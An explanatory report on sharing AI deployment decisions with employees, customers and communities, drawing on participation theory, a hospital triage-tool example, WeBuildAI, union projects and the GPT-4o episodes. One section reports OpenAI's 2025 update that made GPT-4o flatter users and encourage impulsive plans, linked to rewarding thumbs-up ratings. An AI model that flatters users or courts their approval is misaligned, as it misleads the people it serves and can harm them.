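# Employees, customers and communities in decisions about deploying AI

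## What sharing a deployment decision means

A deployment decision is any choice about whether, where, on what terms and for how long an organisation uses an AI system, including the choice to withdraw it. The organisation is the deployer, and it often buys the system from another company, the vendor. Managers normally make these decisions, but some deployers share them with stakeholders, who are people or groups that the system affects or that can affect it. Stakeholders are mainly employees, customers and communities. Deployers may share decisions voluntarily or because a law or contract requires it.

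Diaz (2026) reports in *The new voice in health system AI decisions* that workers at the American health systems Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help shape AI investments and the design of tools. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have won AI guardrails in a new labour contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The value of such arrangements depends on what the workers can do when management disagrees with them.

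### One tool, six decisions

Suppose managers at a city hospital believe nurses notice some deteriorating patients too late. A vendor offers a tool that reads vital signs, nurses' typed notes and past records, then ranks the patients on each ward by how urgently a nurse should see them.

There is a serious case for such a tool. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over six hours, a patient's heart rate rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125, and only the last figure looks alarming. A model can follow the whole trend and combine it with a note of nausea, or an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

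Before buying a tool, the hospital has to define its problem. Managers think the problem is late detection. A ward nurse may know that staff already spot these patients but cannot get to them because each nurse covers too many beds. In that case, ranking patients would change the order in which they are seen but would not shorten the queue. Patients and their families know which symptoms they reported that nobody wrote down. Local residents know who in the district comes to hospital late or never, and therefore who has little history in the records the tool uses. A group that is absent at this stage will find it hard to argue later that the hospital needed two more nurses instead of the tool.

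The hospital next chooses whether to buy or build the tool. A purchase contract can settle whether the hospital sees error rates for different groups of patients, whether it can adjust the tool, whether the vendor may reuse patient data, and what it costs to leave early. If nurses first see the product after the contract is signed, these terms are already fixed. The vendor may not have consulted any nurses either. Goettl complains that some AI companies employ physicians as their clinical experts and forget nurses.

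Bedside knowledge matters most during the pilot. Hagland reports Goettl's view that a nurse who specialises in informatics knows the path an alert takes through the electronic record, while a triage nurse knows how the same alert affects an examination already under way. Goettl wants both involved. A pilot that measures only how many patients the tool flagged early will miss the interruptions it caused, and Goettl's main worry is that tools built without nurses will add to their burden.

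At launch, the hospital sets the terms of use, including whether a nurse may ignore the ranking and who is responsible if a patient near the bottom of the list collapses. Wells and Park (2026) found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance about responsibility for errors. Their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. It begins with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who can't find anyone with the power to override the AI that schedules her shifts. One of her patients throws a shoe at a screen that can't process his accent. Because the nurse is a composite, her story illustrates what can go wrong but doesn't show how often it does.

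Monitoring continues for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor updates the model, and managers may find new uses for the rankings, such as checking how fast each nurse responds. Call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente already say that surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings before quality and safety, according to The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). Patients face a different risk. If the tool regularly ranks one group too low, each patient sees only a long wait, and only someone with figures for the whole hospital can see the pattern. Yet outside influence tends to fade at this stage. A guest essay on the policy website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, argues that even highly participatory projects often dissolve at launch, and control then returns to whoever built or commissioned the system (*To be truly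 participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*).

The last decision is whether to withdraw the tool. By then the hospital may have cut jobs because it was relying on it, which makes the tool harder to switch off. The New York State Nurses Association blames an AI tool for 12 layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Residents also have a stake, since many of them will later depend on the hospital and its remaining staff.

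### Who can stop the tool

A group can have four levels of influence over any of these six decisions. The simplest way to tell the levels apart is to ask who could stop the tool.

| Level | What the hospital owes the group | Who can stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | An account of what it plans or has decided | Management alone |
| Consulted | A hearing before it decides | Management alone, though the group may persuade it |
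| Deciding jointly | A shared decision, under rules that neither side can change alone | Management, or the group if it has enough votes or if deadlock means no launch |
| Able to veto | The group's consent | Management or the group, each acting alone |

Consultation, in this sense, means asking people for their views while keeping the right to decide without them. It can still change a great deal if managers listen. Joint decision is harder to read from the outside, because everything turns on the voting rule and on what happens when the two sides cannot agree. Nurses with four seats on a committee of nine decide jointly in name and lose every contested vote. (In some countries works councils, bodies that employees elect, hold firmer rights of this kind by law.)

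A veto is the strongest of the four positions at launch, but it has two weaknesses. It lets the nurses refuse the tool on offer, but not design a better one or hire more staff. It also works only when the hospital needs their consent, so once the tool is running, they can't use the veto to remove it unless the original agreement expires or requires fresh consent for each major update. A group that wants to be able to withdraw a tool later should therefore bargain for an end date, which may matter more than the veto.

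The same group can be at different levels for different decisions, and the deployer usually chooses the level. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications on participatory AI and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners who had written some of them. Several interviewees from the public sector described laws that required agencies to use AI risk-assessment tools, so stakeholders could discuss how to deploy the AI but not whether to deploy it. Often, if not always, the people who ran the projects also decided who counted as a stakeholder and what role each one played. In the hospital, people invited to "help us roll out the ranking tool" are not being asked the most important question, which is whether to use it at all.

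### Arnstein's ladder

The idea of sorting participation by power comes from Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she defined participation as citizen power and arranged it on eight rungs. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, which she called non-participation because officials use them to "educate" or "cure" the people they claim to involve. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because citizens hear and speak but officials still decide. Placation includes giving a few hand-picked residents seats on a board where others can outvote them. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

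Arnstein's test of shared power was whether officials could change the rules on their own. In Philadelphia, residents refused to endorse the city's application for Model Cities money and rewrote the section on participation. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, over $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. Because residents held a minority of seats, their veto came from the rule about disagreements, and federal law still left the final decision to the council. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five cities in the programme shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of them angry residents had demanded it.

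On Arnstein's ladder, a higher rung is a better one, but some of her own evidence fits poorly with that judgement. Planners in Denver assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. Residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. This was consultation, which Arnstein classed as a "token" rung, yet it changed the plan. The ladder also has only two groups, the powerful and the powerless, a simplification that Arnstein acknowledged. The hospital has at least four, and giving one group more power does not necessarily help the others. If nurses gained full control of the ranking tool, they might set it to produce fewer alerts, which would ease their shifts but could harm patients.

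### Fung's three questions

Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, thought the ladder was a useful corrective to naive enthusiasm but "obsolete and defective" for analysis, because it combines a measure of influence with the judgment that more influence is better. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (Fung, 2006) replaced it with three separate questions.

- Who takes part? The options include anyone who turns up, people whom organisers recruit from under-represented groups, a random sample, unpaid volunteers with a deep interest in the matter, and paid representatives.
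- How do they communicate and decide? They may only listen, state their preferences, or develop them by learning about the issue. In more demanding settings they bargain, or deliberate towards an agreement on the basis of reasons. Often experts simply decide.
- What authority do they have? At the low end participants only educate themselves. Above that they influence public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide directly.

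Because the questions are separate, Fung could ask which combination suits which problem. When officials have lost touch with the public, a representative and well-briefed group may restore legitimacy even without formal power. When the existing decision-makers are unjust, he argued, advice is not enough, because those who benefit from the injustice typically ignore it. His example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, which moved decisions about its capital budget to open neighbourhood assemblies. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75 to 98 per cent and sewer coverage from 45 to 98 per cent, though he gave no comparison with similar cities. To make a service work, he favoured giving real authority to a small number of committed people, such as the residents who planned local policing with Chicago officers. He concluded that no single design serves legitimacy, justice and effectiveness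 together.

This advice is more practical for the hospital than "climb higher". If managers fear that the public will distrust the tool, they might brief a random sample of patients and ask for recommendations. If they fear that poorer patients will fall in the ranking, those patients need a body that can block the tool. If the tool may fail on the ward, giving a few triage nurses months of paid time and the power to change its settings would help more than a public meeting.

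Fung's scheme gives no basis for choosing among these aims. Dean (2017), in *Beyond radicalism and resignation*, objects that classifications by design features show which forms achieve which goals but not which goals are desirable. He also asks whether participants negotiate the terms of their participation or the organiser prescribes them. A committee of nurses could score well on all three of Fung's questions and still have no say over its agenda.

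### When collaboration works

Neither scheme explains why some attempts at sharing decisions succeed and others collapse. Ansell and Gash (2008) studied that problem in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* by comparing 137 published cases. Under their strict definition, a public agency starts the forum, and people from outside the state share directly in the decision and are never "merely" consulted. The forum has a formal structure, meets as a group, aims at consensus even if it fails to reach one, and deals with public policy or management.

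Several conditions recurred in the cases that went well. The parties had roughly balanced power, or someone actively supported the weaker ones. They had reasons to take part, though these weakened when people saw their input as only advisory. Leaders whom the participants trusted kept the process honest, with clear rules and face-to-face meetings, and early "small wins" built confidence. Past conflict made all this harder, but even bitter opponents could work together if neither could get what it wanted alone. Friendly parties could fail because one of them had an easier way to get what it wanted.

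That finding applies to the hospital. Management can sign the contract without the nurses, which is easier than sharing the decision. But it needs their cooperation to make the tool work, because nurses who distrust a ranking can learn to click past it. Managers who see this before they sign have a reason to share the decision. Patients have much less bargaining power, so by this reasoning they would need deliberate support, such as independent technical advice.

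The evidence is weaker on results than on process. Ansell and Gash hoped to test their cases statistically but gave up because the studies were too uneven. Very few studies measured whether policy improved, so their conditions predict whether people will collaborate, but not whether patients will be safer. Their definition also leaves out private bodies acting alone, so the theory doesn't cover a private hospital that invites its nurses to decide with it, or most companies that deploy AI.

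### What remains in dispute

Research on participation in AI still takes much of its vocabulary from Arnstein and Fung, and it has inherited the same arguments, including whether participation changes decisions at all. The OECD essay cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which only consulted communities on narrow details of implementation. Critics call the worst cases participation-washing, the use of apparent participation to legitimise a decision that participants could not influence. But consultation sometimes does change the outcome, as in the case of the Denver planners, so the number of consultations cannot settle whether participation changes decisions.

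People also disagree about the money and time that sharing a decision takes. The same essay favours giving communities binding authority, yet it concedes that travel, translation and payment for participants in a project in Malawi exceeded a typical AI development budget. Ansell and Gash advise against collaboration when an agency must act fast, but add that time spent on agreement can save time in implementation. For example, a hospital that doesn't consult its nurses before deploying an AI system may face delays later.

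The people who take part may also not represent everyone affected. Fung noted that meetings open to everyone tend to attract wealthier and better-educated people. Some AI projects do not invite the people concerned. Delgado and colleagues describe one on educational AI in which teachers were asked to imagine themselves as the children who would use it. The patients with most to lose from a bad ranking, such as those too ill or confused to speak for themselves, are the least likely to sit on a panel.

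It is unclear whether participants can influence the model itself. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and recorded every stage at which people took part. They took part in problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72, deployment in 33, model training in 16 and model development in 9. The OECD essay instead describes communities that take part in design and development but not afterwards. Selection may explain part of the difference, since Mushkani deliberately added cases to widen the coverage of governance and warns that the catalogue is not a census. In the invented hospital, the vendor trained the model before the nurses had heard of it. Unless the contract provides otherwise, they can argue about where the list appears on the screen but not about how the model learned to rank the names on it.

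## Inviting input while the organisation keeps the decision

A hospital can consult nurses and patients about the ranking tool, hear their doubts and still buy it. Critics see this as the main weakness of consultation, while supporters see it as a strength because the organisation that makes the decision also has to answer for it.

### The case for consultation

Faults are cheaper to fix before launch, and outsiders often notice them first. Policymakers in Boston hoped that software for setting school start times would reduce racial disparities. According to *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), they and the developers overlooked constraints that mattered to residents, who objected, and the city never adopted the software. Talking to parents first would probably have cost less than building the unused software.

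Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, makes a business case for inviting input in its guide for companies, *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025). The guide argues that affected people can point out risks, awkward features and misunderstandings of the problem while developers can still act on them. Workers can identify threats to their jobs and wellbeing before an employer automates their tasks. People who have had a say may also trust the product more and use it more. Partnership on AI tells business leaders to expect costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than millions, usually a small share of a research budget. That is cheap for a large company but expensive for a small project like the one in Malawi.

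Consultation also keeps responsibility in one place. If a patient near the bottom of the hospital's list dies, managers and clinicians must answer to the family, the regulator and perhaps a court. If a panel of patients had made the decision, managers could blame the panel, which has no licence to lose and no insurer, and the family might find that nobody was accountable. Participants also disagree, so someone has to choose between them. In *Meeting the Paris Summit Goal for 'More Inclusive' AI*, Park (2025), who leads inclusive research at Partnership on AI, calls this an extremely difficult part of the work because some people's views end up taking priority.

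Partnership on AI writes that in an ideal world, affected communities would have the authority to reject harmful technologies. Its guidance on consultation is for a world in which they lack that authority. The company that pays for a consultation can end it at any time and use the results as it likes. Employees may hold back criticism because they fear for their jobs, and other participants may feel they should be positive. People who already have ties to the company tend to come forward first. Repeated consultation tires people, especially if they must keep retelling painful experiences.

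Partnership on AI also warns against participation-washing. It considers asking people to help design a product that will harm them wrong, so a company needs a procedure for abandoning a project if participants identify a clear danger. If a company would not cancel a project under any circumstances, it should not ask people whether the project is a good idea.

There is less evidence for the benefits of consultation than Partnership on AI's confident business case implies. Partnership on AI concedes that people hear about successes less often than about failures, so its case rests mostly on plausible reasoning. The benefits also depend heavily on how well an organisation carries out the consultation.

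### How to run a participatory workshop

A participatory workshop is a structured session in which affected people help define a problem, design a system or judge it. Before sending invitations, the hospital should list what participants can still change. They may be able to reject the ranking tool, or only to adjust its alerts. If managers have already signed the contract, they should say so in the invitation.

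The organisers then write down whom they want and why. A representative sample is not always best. For the ranking tool, a small group might include night-shift nurses, an interpreter, patients with long-term illnesses and relatives of patients who are too confused to speak for themselves. An open invitation is unlikely to reach all of them. When Lee and colleagues recruited volunteers by email for the project described below, all but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a background survey had a university degree. Partnership on AI recommends working with trusted local organisations to find people the usual networks miss. Nurses should also be able to meet without their managers present.

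Participants give up time, so the organisers should pay them and cover travel, childcare and interpreters. Nurses should attend during paid hours. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, which is modest for people whose judgements went straight into an algorithm.

A briefing explains in plain language what the tool does, how it fails, what the hospital has already decided and how it will use people's comments. Participants should know whether they can withdraw their comments later and whether they must sign a confidentiality agreement. The wording should also be neutral. Lee and colleagues, for example, avoided the words "democratic" and "equal" when explaining a voting method to participants, so as not to make it sound attractive.

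Good exercises give people something specific to work on. The organisers might show nurses two invented patients, ask which one needs attention first, and have them explain their reasoning aloud. Participants could also draw a map of everyone who runs the system, checks it or is affected by it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a workshop on Avola, a system listed in a public register of algorithms. Six participants each drew a map, adding missing organisations and marking points that the register did not explain. The researchers then merged the maps and coloured the contributions by group, which showed clear differences. Staff from civil-society organisations, for example, concentrated on technical details, oversight and complaints channels. Six people are too few to show what such groups think in general, but their maps show how much a single expert could have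 left out.

Organisers should record disagreement instead of averaging it away. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes studies in Montréal in which residents rated and ranked pictures of streets, and some also discussed them in small groups. Discussion brought people closer on some criteria but did not remove their differences. Residents agreed more about visible features than about whether a street was inclusive.

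Another of Mushkani's workshops shows how a summary can hide indifference. Residents compared images from an AI model that researchers had adjusted to local preferences with images from the original model. They favoured the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. An organisation could truthfully report that the adjusted model won 70 per cent of the comparisons in which residents had a preference, but it won only a third of all comparisons, and residents had no preference in more than half.

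Finally, the hospital sends participants its summary to correct, then a list of what it accepted or refused and why. It might agree to quieter alerts at night, and give a date and the name of the person responsible. It might refuse to show patients their own rank because the rank changes every few minutes. Participants may still disagree with the refusal, but they can now dispute the reason. Partnership on AI advises companies to tell people which suggestions they will not adopt. The list also protects against participation-washing, because a company that changed nothing would have to say so in writing.

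### How to set up an advisory board

A workshop ends after a few sessions, but the vendor will keep updating the ranking tool for years, and an advisory board can follow those changes for longer. Partnership on AI's *Stakeholder Engagement in the Context of AI* lists community advisory boards, whose members meet regularly to comment on specific products, as one method companies can use. Such a board cannot block the organisation's decisions, so its influence depends heavily on the rules it works under.

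The first rules concern who appoints members and who can dismiss them. If the chief executive does both, critics may never be appointed or may soon be dismissed. The hospital could let nurses and patient groups nominate members for fixed terms, and allow dismissal only for reasons set out in advance. These rules will not help a board that has no influence or that managers bypass. Boards at Google and at Axon, a maker of police equipment, failed publicly.

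A written charter states which matters managers must bring to the board and when. For the ranking tool, these could include the purchase contract, the results of the pilot, every major update and any new use of the data. Without such a list, managers can wait to consult the board until the decisions have been made. The board also needs the right to add items to its own agenda. Otherwise managers could fill its meetings with minor questions, such as alert sounds, and never mention that the hospital has started using the tool to time nurses.

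The board cannot judge an AI system without seeing the contract, reports of failures and error rates for different groups of patients. It also needs some money for an independent technical adviser. Company lawyers may resist sharing documents, particularly any that suggest the company is liable for harm. A reasonable compromise is to keep patient records and genuine trade secrets confidential but leave members free to discuss their conclusions.

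The charter should let the board publish its advice in its own words, including any dissent. If the hospital controls publication, it can quote only the favourable parts. Members also risk their reputations, since the public may assume they approved a tool they opposed.

Management should then have to reply in writing, with reasons, before it acts. Suppose the board advises the hospital not to use rankings to measure how fast nurses respond. The hospital can still do it, but it must first explain why. If nurses later start rushing from bed to bed to protect their scores, anyone can compare the board's warning with the hospital's reply, which makes ignoring good advice more embarrassing.

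### Letting people's models vote

Workshops and boards produce advice that someone else has to turn into software. WeBuildAI, an early experiment, tried to remove that step. Lee and colleagues spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Staff chose where each donation went, and on a busy day one person might handle more than 100. They often picked whatever was convenient, and 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, so someone had to decide how much farther volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

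The researchers recruited 23 participants from among staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation.

The researchers then fitted a model to each person's choices. The model scores each possible recipient by multiplying each factor by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a volunteer's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time, and both factors run from 0 to 1. A pantry with a poverty level of 0.8 and a travel time of 0.5 scores 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. A shelter with values of 0.4 and 0.1 scores 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.0, so the model ranks the pantry higher. People are not perfectly consistent, so the method assumes that each choice contains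 some random error. The closer two scores are, the more often a person will pick the lower-scoring recipient. A computer searches for the weights that best fit the person's choices.

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Lee and colleagues report that ten of the 15 participants who compared the two versions preferred the model fitted to their choices. The two methods sometimes brought out different values in the same person. One staff member stressed poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs. She decided that the model fitted to her comparisons was closer to what mattered in practice. The fitted models varied in accuracy, predicting between 56 and 94 per cent of a person's answers on 50 new pairs. The lowest figure is little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

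When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. With *m* options, the option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. If there are three options, first place gets two points, second one and third none. The option with the most points wins. Here is an invented example with three voters.

| Voter and ranking | Shelter | Pantry | After-school club |
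|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member: shelter, pantry, club | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation: club, pantry, shelter | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer: pantry, shelter, club | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Each option has one first-place ranking, so a vote on first choices alone would end in a tie. The pantry, which nobody ranked last, wins under the Borda count.

This example gives everyone an equal vote, but all but one participant thought some groups should count for more. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to staff, 24 to recipient organisations, 19 to volunteers and 11 to donors. With these weights, and donors left out, the three voters in the table give the shelter 46 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 111 points and the pantry 46 × 1 + 24 × 1 + 19 × 2 = 108. The shelter now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Participants gave the most votes to staff, who already made the decisions,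 because they ran the service and knew it best.

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Under the algorithm, the half of the organisations that received the least got about 20 per cent of donations, compared with about 5 per cent when staff chose. The median poverty rate in recipients' areas rose from 18.3 per cent to 21.6. The median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the fairer distribution did not require longer drives. However, the simulation included only some of the practical limits that staff faced, and the researchers did not compare the algorithm with one designed by experts alone. The test suggests that the algorithm could improve on the old system, but not that participation caused the improvement.

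All participants said that involving several groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. Yet one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. People may reasonably lose trust when openness reveals a real disagreement.

The charity still kept the final decision. The tool showed staff the top twelve recommendations, and a person chose among them. The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues left them out partly because most knew nothing about how the service worked, and partly because the charity did not have their contact details. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for them.

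The design still attracts interest. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote among AI models that different groups contribute, although its researchers built and ran their systems centrally.

### What customers can do

Few customers will ever join a workshop or a board. Companies usually learn what they think from ratings, complaints, customer councils and lost sales.

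Ratings are the easiest of these to collect. Chatbot users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company can add up millions of clicks. It can also run an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Both methods work well for finding out which version people like, but the company learns little about why they like it or what happens to them afterwards.

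A complaint reports a fault, while an appeal asks the company to reverse a particular decision. If an insurer's AI rejects a claim, the customer needs to know the reason and to reach a person who can overturn the decision. A successful appeal helps other customers only if the insurer tracks appeals and fixes the fault behind them. Complaints can give a false picture of what most people want. A staff member at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared a great deal about short drives. When she saw their models, she realised that she had mostly been hearing from the ones who complained.

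A customer council is a group of customers who meet regularly with the company to explain problems in detail and ask about future plans. But the company often chooses the members, and it has good reason to choose its biggest buyers. In the hospital example, the vendor's customer is the hospital, so the vendor's council would probably include hospital executives, who may want to save money on staff, but no nurses or patients.

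Customers can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and contrasted it with "voice", which means staying and trying to change things. Leaving costs the company money, so it can have more force than advice. But customers need a good alternative, and a patient in an ambulance does not have one. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews research suggesting that users are more likely to protest together when a company decides alone, gives them few ways to object and would be hard to leave. All three conditions help to explain one of the two disputes in 2025 over GPT-4o, an OpenAI model behind ChatGPT.

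### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more flattering. The model also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring them with several "reward signals" and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery under control. The user ratings probably made the flattery worse, but OpenAI did not claim they were the only cause.

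User approval also affected the decision to launch. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery yet. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Supporters of consultation can point out that the flattering version might have stayed if users' ratings had been binding votes. OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Keeping the decision allowed the company to correct its mistake quickly, but it also had full authority when it misread the feedback.

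OpenAI promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when ratings looked good. It also planned to let interested users test some models before release. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and that the company would offer more choice.

### The model that users brought back

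When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no transition period, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, quoting the release notes (Willison, 2025). Old conversations then opened in the new model.

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested on Reddit and X, and some cancelled their subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a post reproduced by Willison that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it when deciding how long to keep older models. The company soon made GPT-4o available by default to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT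 users*.

The protesters had more than one complaint. Lai analysed 1,482 posts from X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and about 13 per cent mentioned relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many people were angry about losing the choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts over nine days, so they cannot show what most users thought. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts. People discussed OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company about as often as they discussed their experiences with GPT-4o.

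Someone who had built a business process around GPT-4o and lost it overnight could have had a fair complaint about the lack of notice, even if the new model was better and safer. Some people doubt that OpenAI should have listened to the protest, because they see it as a sign of a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to resist its removal. That may be true of some users, but it is not a reason to dismiss complaints about the lack of notice.

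GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for about six months after OpenAI restored it. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model on 13 February. It said that users' feedback had shaped the personality and creative abilities of two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This percentage is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say whether it included free users, who had not regained access to the model. Even 0.1 per cent of 500 million people would be half a million. Users had fifteen days' notice, which was more than they got the first time but not what many would consider "plenty".

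Organisations on business and education plans could use GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some individual users tried to build replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. In October 2026, campaigners were still asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that would let other people run it, in a campaign covered by the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Other companies' software can still use GPT-4o, but OpenAI plans to end that access on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

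The users won extra time and some changes to later models, but no right to keep GPT-4o and no vote on when OpenAI would retire it. Their influence depended on OpenAI wanting to keep them as customers, and it shrank as most people moved to newer models.

### What ratings miss

A rating records how someone feels soon after using a product. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit their job may give an enthusiastic "yes" a thumbs-up, then regret taking the advice three months later. Average ratings can also hide serious harm. If an update slightly pleases 950 people and puts 50 in danger, 95 per cent of the 1,000 may still rate it well.

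People who are not customers do not get to rate the product. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to send his sister a furious message, and it tells him that he is right to be angry. He may give the answer a thumbs-up, but his sister cannot rate it. A landlord may be delighted with an AI tool that screens tenants. The people it wrongly rejects are not the vendor's customers and may not know that the tool exists. At the hospital, nurses can rate the alerts they receive, but a patient whom the tool ranks too low has no way to give feedback.

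Partnership on AI similarly distinguishes testing a product with users from consulting stakeholders more widely. An organisation testing a chatbot might ask users which personality they prefer. In a wider consultation, it would also ask what could happen if people came to depend on that personality for health advice.

Companies can fill some of these gaps by contacting users again after several weeks, testing for specific harms and looking separately at the groups most at risk. After the flattering update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might help the person who quit their job, but not the sister or the rejected tenant. To learn about them, a company would have to accept complaints from people without an account, seek out the people its product affects, or put its plans to a panel of citizens chosen by lot.

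## Giving employees legal rights over AI at work

Supporters of legal rights for employees point out that employees depend on their employer. Users who wanted GPT-4o back could cancel their subscriptions, but a nurse who objects to the hospital's ranking tool would have to give up her salary to leave, and the manager who hears her objection also sets her shifts and writes her reference. If workers have no rights, an employer can listen to them and then do what it had already planned. Supporters therefore want duties that an employer can't drop when they become inconvenient, including duties to disclose its plans, negotiate and, on some matters, wait for consent.

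In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, labour law professors Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue for giving employees legal rights over AI at work. They say workers who hear about a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence over it. They cite an EU survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in which 42 per cent already used AI or algorithmic management (software that does a manager's tasks, such as assigning work or judging performance).

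Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that software monitors the performance of 19 per cent of EU workers, allocates tasks to 18 per cent and sets the hours of 10 per cent, according to Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026). Workers under such systems reported more time pressure and stress. This doesn't prove that the software caused the stress, since employers may monitor the most pressured jobs most closely. Finunions, which represents Finnish trade unions in Brussels, quotes David Espinosa Gutiérrez of the service workers' federation UNI Europa, who says workers cannot genuinely negotiate without information about the systems.

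### The Scandinavian union projects

Unions reached similar conclusions about computers fifty years ago. In the early 1970s the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard to find out how computers would affect its members. Nygaard's team first planned to write reports, but later decided that the project's results would be the actions the union took because of it. Local branches began to study the planning and control systems in their own factories. In 1975 Norway's main union confederation and the employers' federation signed an agreement that required employers to explain new computer systems early and in language that non-specialists could understand. It also allowed workers to elect stewards who specialised in the subject.

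In similar projects in Sweden and Denmark, workers could criticise the systems on the market but had no better ones to choose from, a problem that a veto does not solve. The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981 with the Nordic graphic workers' unions, tried to design a better system. Typographers and computer scientists planned tools for laying out newspaper pages and tested their ideas with crude mock-ups, using a cardboard box as the laser printer. This let the typographers try a new way of working before anyone had written the software.

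These projects started participatory design, the tradition behind today's workshops. Designers in other countries often used the mock-ups without involving a union, so they lacked the bargaining power that had made employers pay attention.

### From plan to agreement under German law

Germany gives employees some of the strongest legal rights over AI at work. Under its Works Constitution Act, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff who are eligible to vote. The council can enforce its rights in court but cannot call a strike. A 2021 reform added three provisions to the act that mention AI by name.

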